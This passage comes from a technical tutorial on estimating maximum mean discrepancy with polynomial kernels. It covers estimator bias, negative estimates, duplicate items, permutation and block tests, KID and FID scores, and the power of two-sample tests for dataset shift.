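(1/m) E k(x, x) + (1 − 1/m) E k(x, x′).

The correct value is E k(x, x′), so the error from the first sample is (1/m)(E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)). The second sample adds an error of the same form, and the total is

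bias = (1/m)(E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)) + (1/n)(E k(y, y) − E k(y, y′)).

The bias is never negative. E k(x, x) is the mean squared length of φ(x), and E k(x, x′) is the squared length of the mean embedding, so their difference is the sum of the features' variances. The biased estimate is the squared distance between two sample averages in feature space. Each average differs from its mean embedding by a random amount, so the distance between the two averages is positive even when the mean embeddings are the same.

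Suppose both samples contain 100 draws from the standard normal distribution, and the kernel is cubic with γ = c = 1. The second, fourth and sixth moments of this distribution are 1, 3 and 15, and its odd moments are 0. A self-comparison therefore averages

E(x² + 1)³ = 15 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 28,

and a comparison of two independent draws averages

E(xx′ + 1)³ = 0 + 3 × 1 + 0 + 1 = 4.

The difference is 24, so the bias is 24/100 + 24/100 = 0.48, although the true squared MMD is 0. Shifting the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation would give a squared MMD of 0.49. Someone who looks only at the biased estimate could easily mistake two samples from the same distribution for samples with a shift of that size.

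The bias is inversely proportional to sample size, at 0.048 with 1,000 points in each sample and 0.0048 with 10,000. When the samples differ in size, the bias depends mostly on the smaller one. With 10,000 in-distribution points and 100 candidate points, it is still 0.24, and collecting more in-distribution data would hardly reduce it.

### Higher degrees and longer vectors

The inner product of a vector with itself is a sum of squares, so nothing in it cancels. The inner product of two unrelated vectors, once the data are centred, contains positive and negative terms that mostly do cancel. Raising both to a power widens the gap between them. For two samples of 100 standard normal draws and γ = c = 1, the bias grows quickly with the degree:

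| Degree | E k(x, x) | E k(x, x′) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 188 | 16 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 1,656 | 56 | 32 |

Longer vectors have a similar effect. With d independent standard normal coordinates and the same cubic kernel, E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′) equals d(d + 2)(d + 7), which is 24 for one coordinate and 1,091,400 for a hundred. With a hundred coordinates and 100 points per sample, the bias is about 21,800, while a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in one coordinate gives a squared MMD of only about 12.

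KID's kernel divides the dot product by d, which shrinks both the bias and the squared MMD but does not solve the problem. For 1,024 coordinates and γ = 1/d, comparing a point with itself gives a value close to (1 + 1)³ = 8, and comparing different points gives a value close to 1. The bias is therefore about 7/m + 7/n, or 0.014 with 1,000 points in each sample. The same shift in one coordinate now gives a squared MMD of about 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the bias. Leaving out the diagonal terms removes this bias, which is about fifty times as large as the unbiased estimate's variation of roughly 0.0003 from one pair of samples to the next. That variation is still larger than the squared MMD, so so small a shift remains undetectable.

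### Wrong rankings

The bias can change how candidate sets rank because it differs from set to set. This example again uses single numbers and the cubic kernel, with a standard normal in-distribution sample large enough for its share of the bias to be negligible. A candidate set of 100 points from the same distribution has an average biased estimate of 0.24. A second candidate set, with 2,000 points and a true squared MMD of 0.1, has an average biased estimate of about 0.11. On average, the biased estimate is therefore higher for the set with no shift.

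Using equal sample sizes does not fully solve this, because the bias is also smaller for less varied candidate data, so the biased estimate generally favours such sets. Suppose a third candidate set has 100 points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.9. The true squared MMD is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. Its features vary less than those of the standard normal, so its bias is 0.185 and the biased estimate averages 0.215. A candidate set drawn from the standard normal itself averages 0.24, so the third set appears closer to the in-distribution data than a set with the same distribution.

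In a permutation test with two samples of equal size, the biased and unbiased estimates give the same result. Reshuffling does not change the sum of the diagonal terms, and both estimates rank the reshuffled samples in the same order. The bias matters when someone interprets the value itself or compares it with values from other datasets.

### Negative values

Squared MMD is a squared distance and cannot be negative, but its unbiased estimate can. If P = Q, the estimate has expected value zero, so unless it is always zero, some samples must give negative values to balance the positive ones.

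With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy on single numbers, the biased estimate is the squared difference between the two sample means. The unbiased estimate is that quantity minus the squared standard error of the difference. It is negative whenever the sample means are less than one standard error apart, which happens about 68% of the time in large samples from the same distribution. A negative estimate means that the samples differ by less than chance alone would produce on average, and a more negative value is not evidence of a closer match.

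The biased estimate is never below zero, so the unbiased estimate can fall below zero by at most the amount that removing the diagonal terms subtracts. In the example with two samples of 100, that amount averages 0.48.

Some programs clip negative estimates to zero. This raises some estimates and lowers none, so the result is again too high on average. With the linear kernel and P = Q, the biased estimate averages one squared standard error, the unbiased estimate averages zero, and the clipped estimate averages 0.48 squared standard errors, almost half the original bias. Averaging over many subsets of the data does not remove this bias if the program clips each estimate first, because the average converges to the same positive number.

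Taking a square root can bias the average in either direction. A negative estimate has no real square root, so the analyst must clip or discard it, and either choice pushes the average up when the true value is zero. When the true value is well above zero, the average root is too low. Suppose the true squared MMD is 0.04 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.07. The estimates average 0.04, but their square roots, 0.10 and 0.26, average 0.18, which is below the true MMD of 0.20. It is safer to report the squared value with its sign and, if a reader needs the unsquared distance, to take one root after all averaging.

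Jiang and colleagues follow this practice. Their Kernel Text Discrepancy is the unbiased estimate of squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel on text features, and they keep negative values. A validation set of real web text scored 0.000002 against their reference texts, while the closest of the language models they tested scored 0.017.

### Copied and shared items

Leaving out the diagonal removes a point's comparison with itself only when the program knows that it is the same point. If a data file contains every item twice, each item's comparison with its copy counts as a comparison of two different points, and some of the bias returns. Jiang and colleagues derive the effect for kernels with k(x, x) = 1. For a general kernel, repeating each of r items d times raises the unbiased estimate by

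(d − 1)(A − B)/(dr − 1),

where A is the sample's average self-comparison and B is its average comparison of different items. Doubling a file of 100 standard normal draws adds 24/199, or about 0.12, on average with the cubic kernel. The biased estimate stays the same, since the copies do not change any average that includes the diagonal.

Some duplicates are legitimate. Jiang and colleagues keep identical texts that a model generated independently, because removing them would misrepresent the model's output. Similarly, if many users type the same greeting as a prompt, the repetition is part of the distribution. A second copy of a log file adds repetition that is not part of the distribution.

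Items that appear in both datasets have the opposite effect, because they add self-comparisons to the last term of the formula, which is subtracted. If the samples share s items, the estimate falls by about 2s(A − B)/(mn). With the cubic kernel and 10 shared items in two samples of 100, the drop is 0.048. When a sample is compared with itself, the unbiased estimate is exactly −2(A − B)/n. Jiang and colleagues point out that this does not contradict unbiasedness, which assumes two independent samples.

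Passing the same array as both samples, with the rows of the second copy in a different order, shows which estimate an unfamiliar program computes. The biased estimate is zero, apart from rounding, and the unbiased estimate is negative. This check fails if the program replaces negative estimates with zero, but its output is then biased anyway.

### The version for samples of equal size

When m = n, papers sometimes use a slightly different unbiased estimate. It takes the points in pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and averages

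h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

over all i ≠ j. This leaves out the self-comparisons, as before, and also the m paired cross terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ). With independent samples there is no statistical need to drop the cross terms, since xᵢ and yᵢ are separate draws like any others. The benefit is a simpler formula, a single average over pairs, which makes the theory easier. Gretton and colleagues note that this version does not have the smallest possible variance because it ignores some of the data, but that the minimum-variance estimate, which keeps those terms, is almost identical.

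The value of the equal-size version depends on the order of the rows, because shuffling one sample changes which cross terms are left out. Two people with the same data can therefore get slightly different values. The usual estimate does not depend on row order, and it also works for samples of different sizes.

Row order matters more when xᵢ and yᵢ are related, for example if yᵢ is a paraphrase or translation of xᵢ. The paired terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ) are then much larger than the other cross terms, and the usual estimate is too low. The equal-size version drops the paired terms and remains unbiased, provided the pairs are independent of one another. Drawing the two samples from different source items avoids the problem in both versions.

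### Computing the estimate

The calculation needs three tables of kernel values: one within each sample and one between the samples.

```
unbiased_squared_mmd(X, Y, gamma, c, p):
    m = number of rows in X
    n = number of rows in Y
    Kxx = (gamma * X * transpose(X) + c) ^ p    # power of each entry
    Kyy = (gamma * Y * transpose(Y) + c) ^ p
    Kxy = (gamma * X * transpose(Y) + c) ^ p
    set the diagonals of Kxx and Kyy to 0
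    return sum(Kxx) / (m * (m - 1))
         + sum(Kyy) / (n * (n - 1))
         - 2 * sum(Kxy) / (m * n)
```

Setting the diagonal to zero before summing is better than subtracting it afterwards, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision. With 1,000 vectors of 1,024 standard normal coordinates, γ = c = 1 and p = 3, the diagonal entries of Kxx add up to roughly 350 times as much as all the other entries.

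Imaginaire, a software library for generating images, has a KID function of the same form, which builds the same three tables. By default, it sets γ to 1/d and uses the unbiased estimate. Not every library uses the unbiased estimate by default, so it is worth checking before comparing values.

The number of inner products grows with (m + n)². Two samples of 1,000 need about two million, which an ordinary computer handles in moments. Two samples of 100,000 need about 20 billion, and a single 100,000 × 100,000 table takes 80 gigabytes in double precision. The estimate needs only the sums of the table entries, so a program can work through the tables in blocks without storing them whole. Another option is to average unbiased estimates from several smaller subsets, since the average is also unbiased. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose computing time grows only in proportion to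 m + n. It uses far fewer comparisons per data point, so it suits cases where data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

### Bias in image scores

To test the effect of bias, Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using both KID and FID at increasing sample sizes n. Both sets of images come from the same source, so both scores should be close to zero. KID settled near 0, while FID was still about 8.1 at n = 10,000.

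Part of the error in FID has the same origin, although FID has no diagonal terms to leave out. Its first term is the squared distance between the two samples' mean activations, which is the biased estimate of squared MMD with a linear kernel. Its second term compares two covariance matrices. With 2,048 activations per image, each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate from 10,000 images. FID values based on different numbers of images are therefore not comparable, and an FID of 8 on its own is not enough to conclude that two sets of images differ.

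### A floor of 20 in a benchmark table

Bias can also make up most of a published MMD value. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) used MMD to measure shifts between datasets of questions about images, with VQAv2 as the in-distribution dataset. They turned 1,000 items from each dataset into vectors, computed MMD using a Gaussian kernel with a width parameter of 1, and multiplied the results by 10,000 for readability. The second column below shows the values they report for vectors that combine image and question, from a model they had not yet fine-tuned.

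| Dataset | Reported value | After subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (VQAv2) | 20.08 | 0.08 |
| IV-VQA (objects removed from images) | 20.06 | 0.06 |
| VQA-Rephrasings (reworded questions) | 20.16 | 0.16 |
| VQA-CE (counterexamples to shortcuts) | 20.10 | 0.10 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 22.28 | 2.28 |
| VizWiz (users' own photographs) | 23.26 | 3.26 |

The third column follows from the stated settings. A Gaussian kernel gives k(x, x) = 1 for every point, so the 1,000 self-comparisons in each sample contribute 1,000/1,000², or 1/1,000, to the biased estimate. The two samples together contribute 2/1,000, which is 20 in the table's units. The in-distribution values for all six kinds of vector that Huang and colleagues tried lie between 20.02 and 20.17.

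They do not name the estimator alongside these values, so this is an inference from arithmetic. The numbers are hard to explain otherwise, because an unbiased estimate for in-distribution data would be close to 0. Values so near 20 also suggest that the kernel is almost zero between different items, since an average similarity of 0.5 would give a bias of only 10. The Gaussian kernel was probably too narrow for these vectors.

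Huang and colleagues conclude that MMD shows trends similar to those of their main measure, the Mahalanobis distance. The subtraction keeps the datasets in the same order but changes how large the gaps look. The reported value for VizWiz is only 16% higher than the in-distribution value, which makes the shift seem slight. After subtraction, the in-distribution value is almost zero, the values for TextVQA and VizWiz are well above it, and those for the other three datasets are about as close to zero as the in-distribution value.

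The datasets stayed in the same order because each contributed the same number of items. If one had contributed 500 items, its self-comparisons would have added 20 to its score instead of 10, and it would have scored about 30 even with no shift, well above VizWiz.

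## Turning the estimate into a significance test

After the subtraction in the FRAMES-VQA table, the in-distribution data scored 0.08 and the reworded questions 0.16. These scores alone do not show whether the reworded questions differ from the originals, because the unbiased estimate varies between samples and can be positive by chance even when P = Q. Judging a positive estimate requires comparing it with the null distribution, the spread of estimates when both samples come from the same distribution.

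### The null distribution

If P = Q, the difference between the two samples' averages in feature space is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero, and the biased estimate is its squared length. Now choose axes in feature space along which the features are uncorrelated, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the features' variances along those axes. The squared length is a sum with one term per axis, (1/m + 1/n) Σ λₗZₗ², where the Zₗ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zₗ² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and mean 1. Leaving out the diagonal terms subtracts that mean, so the unbiased estimate behaves like

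(1/m + 1/n) Σ λₗ(Zₗ² − 1),

a weighted sum of centred chi-squared variables. The weights λₗ add up to E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′).

Gretton and colleagues proved this result for samples that grow in proportion to each other. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) extends it to cases where one sample grows much faster than the other. The proof requires only that k(x, x) have a finite mean, not that the kernel be characteristic or bounded, so finite moments up to order 2p are again enough for a polynomial kernel.

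A polynomial kernel has at most C(d + p, p) − 1 non-zero weights, whereas a Gaussian kernel generally has infinitely many. The polynomial kernel's features are products of at most p coordinates, and there are C(d + p, p) such products, counting the constant. The constant does not vary, so it does not add a non-zero weight.

For single numbers and a cubic kernel, that leaves three. With γ = c = 1, the features are 1, √3 x, √3 x² and x³. If x is standard normal, the covariance matrix of the last three has eigenvalues of about 16.9, 6 and 1.1, which add up to 24, the difference between 28 and 4 found earlier. With 100 points in each sample, the null distribution is approximately

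0.02 × [16.9(Z₁² − 1) + 6(Z₂² − 1) + 1.1(Z₃² − 1)].

The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.51. Roughly a third of estimates are positive, and 5% exceed about 1.0. An estimate of 0.5 from two such samples would therefore be unremarkable.

The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data, so no fixed table of critical values can exist. The null distribution has a long right tail when one weight dominates, as here, and is close to normal when many weights are of similar size. An analyst could estimate the weights from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, but Wei and colleagues note that a permutation test is usually faster and more effective.

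### Thresholds that assume a bounded kernel

Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold at any sample size and for any distribution, provided that every kernel value lies between 0 and some constant K. For two samples of size m, the first test rejects when the biased estimate of the unsquared MMD reaches

√(2K/m) × (1 + √(2 log(1/α))).

The second rejects when the unbiased estimate of squared MMD reaches

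(4K/√m) × √log(1/α).

Both come from inequalities that limit how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value.

A polynomial kernel on unbounded data has no such K. With the cubic kernel above, comparing a point at 3 with itself gives 1,000, comparing a point at 10 with itself gives about a million, and normally distributed data have no maximum. The largest kernel value in the sample can't serve as K, because the guarantee requires a limit that holds for all possible data. An odd-degree kernel can also be negative, which violates the lower limit. Clipping the data to between −3 and 3 would cap the kernel at 1,000, but it could still fall to −512. Even if we ignored the negative values, the second threshold for 100 points per sample would be about 690, whereas the estimate exceeds 1.0 by chance only 5% of the time.

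Unit-length embeddings satisfy the assumption. With γ = c = 1 and p = 3, the kernel lies between 0 and 8. For 1,000 points per sample and α = 0.05, the square of the first threshold is 0.19 and the second threshold is 1.75. If the embeddings had 1,024 coordinates and were spread evenly over all directions, the unbiased estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003 under the null hypothesis. The thresholds are far too high for ordinary data because they have to cover the worst distribution that K allows.

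In experiments by Gretton and colleagues, tests using either threshold missed many differences, even with a Gaussian kernel, for which K is only 1. On four comparisons of gene-expression data and brain recordings, the test with the second threshold never detected a difference. The test with the first threshold missed 38% of differences in the largest dataset, which had 4,000 points per sample, and almost all in the other three. A test that estimated the null distribution by resampling the pooled data missed at most 3.3% in any of the four.

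### The permutation test

A permutation test obtains the null distribution from the data themselves:

1. Pool the m + n points and compute the kernel for every pair once.
2. Compute the unbiased estimate for the two original samples.
3. Assign m of the pooled points at random to a new first sample and the other n to a new second sample. Compute the estimate again from the same table of kernel values.
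4. Repeat step 3 B times, and count how many shuffled estimates are at least as large as the original one. Call this count r.
5. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + r)/(1 + B), and reject the null hypothesis if p is at most α.

A shuffle changes only which entries of the table go into which sum, so even a thousand shuffles are affordable.

The test works because the pooled points are exchangeable when P = Q. They are then independent draws from a single distribution, so every assignment of points to samples is equally likely. The original estimate is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 estimates, apart from ties, which can only make the test more conservative. The chance that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. This argument doesn't require large samples, a bounded kernel or finite moments. It holds for any kernel fixed in advance, so a poorly chosen kernel reduces power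 without raising the Type I error rate.

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the original assignment as one of the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genomic studies often used r/B instead. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, that formula gives a Type I error rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple tests could remove these false positives. With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so rejecting at level 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles. Many more are advisable, because even with 999, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007 from the random choice of shuffles.

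Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, showed that this proof was incomplete, because shuffled estimates from one dataset are not independent draws from the null distribution. The missing condition is that the allowed shuffles form a group, which means that they include leaving the data unchanged, that each can be undone by an allowed shuffle, and that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single allowed shuffle. The set of all shuffles meets this condition, but the set of "balanced" shuffles, which build each new sample from equal shares of the two original ones, does not, and using it can produce far too many false rejections.

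The null hypothesis is that P = Q, which for a polynomial kernel is a stronger condition than squared MMD being zero. Suppose we use a linear kernel to compare 1,000 numbers with variance 1 and 100 numbers with variance 4, drawn from distributions with the same mean. Squared MMD is zero, but the test rejects about 25% of the time at level 0.05, because shuffling spreads the more variable points over both samples and understates the variation in the smaller one. These rejections are correct because P and Q differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that their means differ. Using samples of equal size largely avoids this problem.

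Seldon's Alibi Detect, a library for monitoring deployed models, runs a permutation test on the unbiased estimate. According to Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* documentation, the default kernel is Gaussian, but users can supply their own. One of the library's three backends, KeOps, requires k(x, x) = 1, which rules out most polynomial kernels.

### A test small enough to do by hand

Take the in-distribution points −1, 0 and 1, the candidate points 2, 3 and 4, and the kernel (xy + 1)². The table of kernel values is:

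| | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 49 | 100 | 169 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 25 | 81 | 169 | 289 |

Without the diagonal, the average kernel value is 2/3 within the first sample and 299/3 within the second. The nine values between the samples average 67/9. The unbiased estimate is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 0.67 + 99.67 − 14.89 = 85.4.

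There are 20 ways to split six points into two labelled samples of three. Swapping the two samples does not change the estimate, so there are ten distinct splits, with estimates of 85.4, 36.6, 25.4, 18.8, −14.6, −21.2, −24.6, −34.6, −34.6 and −36.8. Before rounding, they average exactly zero, and four are positive.

The original split has the largest estimate. Among the other 19 assignments, only the one that swaps the two samples gives an equal estimate, so p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 19) = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three points in each sample, so the test cannot reject at level 0.05 even though the samples do not overlap. With four points in each sample, there are 70 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

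### Near-duplicates and items from one conversation

Exchangeability fails when items within a dataset are related. Suppose each dataset contains 100 conversations of ten prompts each. Prompts from one conversation resemble one another and originally all belong to the same sample. Shuffling individual prompts scatters them across both samples. The shuffled estimates therefore vary less than estimates from two real collections of conversations would, and the test rejects too often.

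Even a weak correlation between samples can raise the Type I error rate well above its nominal level. With a linear kernel on one coordinate and a nominal level of 0.05, the rate is about 16% when prompts in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, and about 40% when the correlation is 0.5. Steps from one agent episode, frames from one video and near-identical copies of one document cause the same problem.

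The remedy is to keep each conversation intact and randomly reassign whole conversations to the two samples. These shuffles form a group in Hemerik and Goeman's sense, so the test is valid if the conversations themselves are exchangeable. Conversations may differ in length, as long as the program recomputes each sample's size after every shuffle. The number of conversations now limits how small the p-value can be. With three conversations in each dataset, the minimum is again 0.10, however many prompts they contain. Keeping one random prompt from each conversation is simpler but discards data.

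Shuffling whole conversations together corrects the p-value, but the estimate is still too high because comparing examples from the same conversation raises the within-sample averages, much as comparing an example with itself does. Excluding both kinds of comparison from the averages removes this error.

Near-duplicates within one dataset can form a group in the same way. Items that occur in both datasets lower the estimate and can hide a real difference, so the analyst should remove them from one dataset before testing.

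### Kernels and representations tuned on the tested data

The permutation test also requires that the choice of kernel not depend on which points belong to which sample. An analyst who tries five polynomial degrees and reports the smallest p-value breaks this rule. If the five tests were independent and each used a 5% level, at least one would reject 23% of the time under the null hypothesis. The tests share the same data, so the rate is lower, but it probably still exceeds 5%.

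*Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014), a work on exact tests for large datasets, points out that normalisation and similar treatment of the data need not invalidate a permutation test, because exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. The test stays valid if the program centres all points on the pooled mean or sets γ from the typical inner product in the pooled sample, because shuffling changes neither value. If the program calculates the centre or γ from the in-distribution sample alone, it must repeat the calculation after each shuffle or use separate in-distribution data.

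Representations need the same care. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart will separate its training examples even if P = Q, because it memorises them. A network may also represent its training examples differently from new ones, so if the in-distribution sample comes from its training set, fresh data from the same distribution could appear shifted. Using held-out in-distribution data avoids this.

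When tuning is worthwhile, analysts usually split each dataset, choose the kernel and representation on one part, and run the test on the rest. Wei and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs. They used 1,000 of the 2,031 images in CIFAR-10.1 to learn a kernel and kept the other 1,031 for the test. They recommend choosing the kernel with the largest ratio of estimated squared MMD to its estimated standard deviation. Splitting leaves fewer points for the test, so it helps only if the better kernel makes up for the lost data. Related items must stay on the same side of the split, or the two parts are not independent.

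### Averages over blocks

Another way to get a threshold is to divide the data into separate blocks, compute an unbiased estimate in each, and average the results. Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko (2013) developed this into a test in *B-tests*. Estimates from separate blocks are independent, so their average is approximately normal when there are many blocks. Under the null hypothesis, the average is centred on zero, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the block estimates divided by the square root of the number of blocks, which gives a threshold without shuffling the data.

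The block estimate is noisier than the full one because it never compares points in different blocks. With 10,000 points per sample in ten blocks of 1,000, its null variance is about ten times that of the full estimate. Zaremba and colleagues measured how many samples their tests needed to keep both error rates at 5% on a difficult synthetic problem, using a Gaussian kernel. The full estimate with 1,000 shuffles needed 190, blocks of size √n needed 886, and blocks of two needed 26,400. But for 2,000 samples, the full test took 129 seconds on their computer, while the √n version took 0.06 seconds. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) prefers tests on the full estimate because block tests save computation but lose power.

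The normal approximation can be poor when there are few blocks, because the null distribution of each block's estimate is skewed. In one experiment on music recordings, Zaremba and colleagues found a Type I error rate of 0.6% instead of the intended 5%.

The plus-or-minus figure reported with many KID scores looks similar but comes from overlapping subsets. Bińkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 images from each set 100 times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the 100 estimates. For one generator of bedroom pictures, these were 0.028 and 0.002. TorchMetrics' *Kernel Inception Distance* also defaults to 100 subsets of 1,000.

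The standard deviation across subsets describes how the estimates vary around their mean for these two datasets. A null distribution describes how estimates vary around zero when P = Q, and obtaining one requires either shuffling labels or drawing new pairs of samples from one distribution. The standard deviation is also different from the standard error of the mean. If ten separate blocks give a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.002, the standard error is 0.002/√10, or about 0.0006. The mean is then more than three standard errors above zero, even though "0.002 ± 0.002" looks like no difference.

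Dividing the standard deviation across subsets by the square root of the number of subsets gives the wrong standard error when the subsets overlap. Bińkowski and colleagues drew their 100 subsets from 25,000 images, so each image appeared in four of them on average. Drawing 10,000 subsets instead would make the apparent standard error ten times smaller without adding any data. If both datasets have exactly 1,000 items, drawing 1,000 without replacement from each returns the whole dataset every time, so the standard deviation is zero apart from rounding, however noisy the estimate is. To test a KID-style average, an analyst can shuffle the pooled items between the two datasets and repeat the whole subset procedure after each shuffle.

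## How sample size and dimension affect power

A permutation test at level 0.05 limits the Type I error rate but not the Type II error rate, so its power can be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. Power depends on how large the squared MMD is relative to the random variation in its estimate. As the sample size grows, this variation shrinks at different rates depending on whether P and Q are equal.

### How fast the variation shrinks

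Let Δ be the difference between the mean embeddings, μ(P) − μ(Q), and let C_P and C_Q be the covariance matrices of the features under P and Q. For two samples of n points each, Wei and colleagues show that the variance of the unbiased estimate is

(4/n) Δᵀ(C_P + C_Q)Δ + 2/(n(n−1)) ‖C_P + C_Q‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is exact for the equal-size version of the estimate and almost exact for the usual one.

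The first term comes from the witness function, whose variance under P is ΔᵀC_PΔ. If P = Q, the witness function is zero everywhere, so only the second term remains and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n. If P and Q differ, the first term usually dominates in large samples, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n.

For one-dimensional standard normal data and the cubic kernel with γ = c = 1, raising n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the null standard deviation of the squared MMD estimate from 0.51 to 0.0051, a factor of 100. If Q's mean is shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same increase cuts the estimate's standard deviation from about 0.99 to 0.083, a factor of only 12. Power still rises, because the true squared MMD stays at 0.49 while the standard deviation falls.

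Wei and colleagues point out that, contrary to several earlier papers, the first term can be zero even when the mean embeddings differ. For example, suppose P gives 1 or −1 and Q gives 2 or −2, with equal probability, and the kernel is (xy + 1)². The distributions differ only in x², which is constant within each, so the witness function is too. Squared MMD is 9, yet the standard deviation of its estimate shrinks like 1/n. In the example of long and short prompts, the features do not vary within P or Q, so every pair of samples gives an estimate of exactly 8.

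### The power formula

Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, derived an approximation for the power of a test with n points per sample:

power ≈ Φ(MMD²/s − c_α/(n s)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimate when P and Q differ, c_α/n is the rejection threshold, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The threshold shrinks like 1/n because the spread of the null distribution does, so c_α is roughly constant.

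The first term is the size of the difference divided by the standard deviation of the estimate, and it grows like √n. The second term, which is subtracted, is the threshold divided by the same standard deviation, and it shrinks like 1/√n. For the cubic kernel and the shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the formula gives a power of about 30% with 100 points per sample, 78% with 500 and 99% with 2,000. The 30% figure is the least reliable, because the estimate is still far from normally distributed with 100 points per sample.

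Sutherland and colleagues proved their result for bounded kernels. Wei and colleagues later proved a similar result without that restriction, so it also applies to polynomial kernels on data with enough finite moments.

### Choosing the degree on held-out data

In large samples the first term dominates, so the best kernel has the largest ratio MMD²/s. The table gives this ratio for polynomial kernels with γ = c = 1 and 500 points per sample. P is the standard normal distribution, and Q has either a mean of 0.2 or a variance of 1.2.

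| Degree | MMD², mean shift | s | Ratio | MMD², variance change | s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.055 | 1.49 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.387 | 1.28 | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.06 | 1.98 | 2.46 | 0.81 |

The quartic kernel gives the largest squared MMD for both the mean shift and the change in variance, but it doesn't give the best ratio of squared MMD to standard deviation for either. For the mean shift, each added degree raises squared MMD but raises the standard deviation by more. The linear kernel misses the change in variance, and the quadratic kernel detects it best. The cubic kernel does worse than the quadratic because a change in variance leaves the third moment at zero, so the third-moment term adds variation without adding to the difference. The quartic kernel performs between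 the two because the fourth moment changes with the variance.

An older method chose the kernel with the largest estimated MMD. Sutherland and colleagues object that this ignores variance. As a result, the older method would pick degree four in both cases in the table.

To choose the degree, an analyst can compute the unbiased estimate and an estimate of s for each candidate degree on the part of the data reserved for tuning. Estimating s requires only sums over the three tables of kernel values, so it needs no further kernel evaluations. When the samples are small relative to the difference, Sutherland and colleagues recommend maximising the whole expression, including the threshold.

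Wei and colleagues add a small constant to the estimated standard deviation, s, so that the ratio does not become very large when s is close to zero. With polynomial kernels, the constant must be small relative to each kernel's values, which can differ a thousandfold between degrees. Otherwise it would penalise kernels with small values.

*Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a related test that compares how an outcome depends on an input. It measured error rates for polynomial kernels of several degrees and Gaussian kernels of several widths on many simulated datasets, where the outcomes differed only in their means. A narrow Gaussian kernel can detect much finer differences than a linear kernel, but it was less efficient at detecting this difference in means.

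### The smallest detectable shift in the mean

A linear kernel makes the effect of sample size and dimension easy to calculate. Let k(x, y) = x·y, and suppose the data have d uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The features are the coordinates themselves, so C_P and C_Q are both the identity matrix. Their sum has d diagonal entries equal to 2, whose squares add up to 4d. The null variance is therefore 8d/(n(n−1)), and the null standard deviation is approximately

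√(8d)/n.

With 1,024 coordinates and 500 points per sample, this is 90.5/500, or 0.18.

The null distribution is close to normal here because it is a sum of many terms of equal weight. At level 0.05 the threshold is therefore 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.30. If the mean moves by a distance δ, squared MMD is δ² and the variance of the estimate becomes 8δ²/n + 8d/n². For 80% power, δ² must exceed the threshold by 0.84 of the new standard deviation:

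δ² = 1.645 √(8d)/n + 0.84 √(8δ²/n + 8d/n²).

Solving this equation gives the smallest shift that the test detects 80% of the time, in units of one coordinate's standard deviation:

| Points per sample | d = 64 | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.53 | 2.14 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

When the dimension d is large, the smallest detectable shift is roughly proportional to d^(1/4)/√n, where n is the sample size. Quadrupling n halves the smallest detectable shift, and multiplying d by 16 roughly doubles it.

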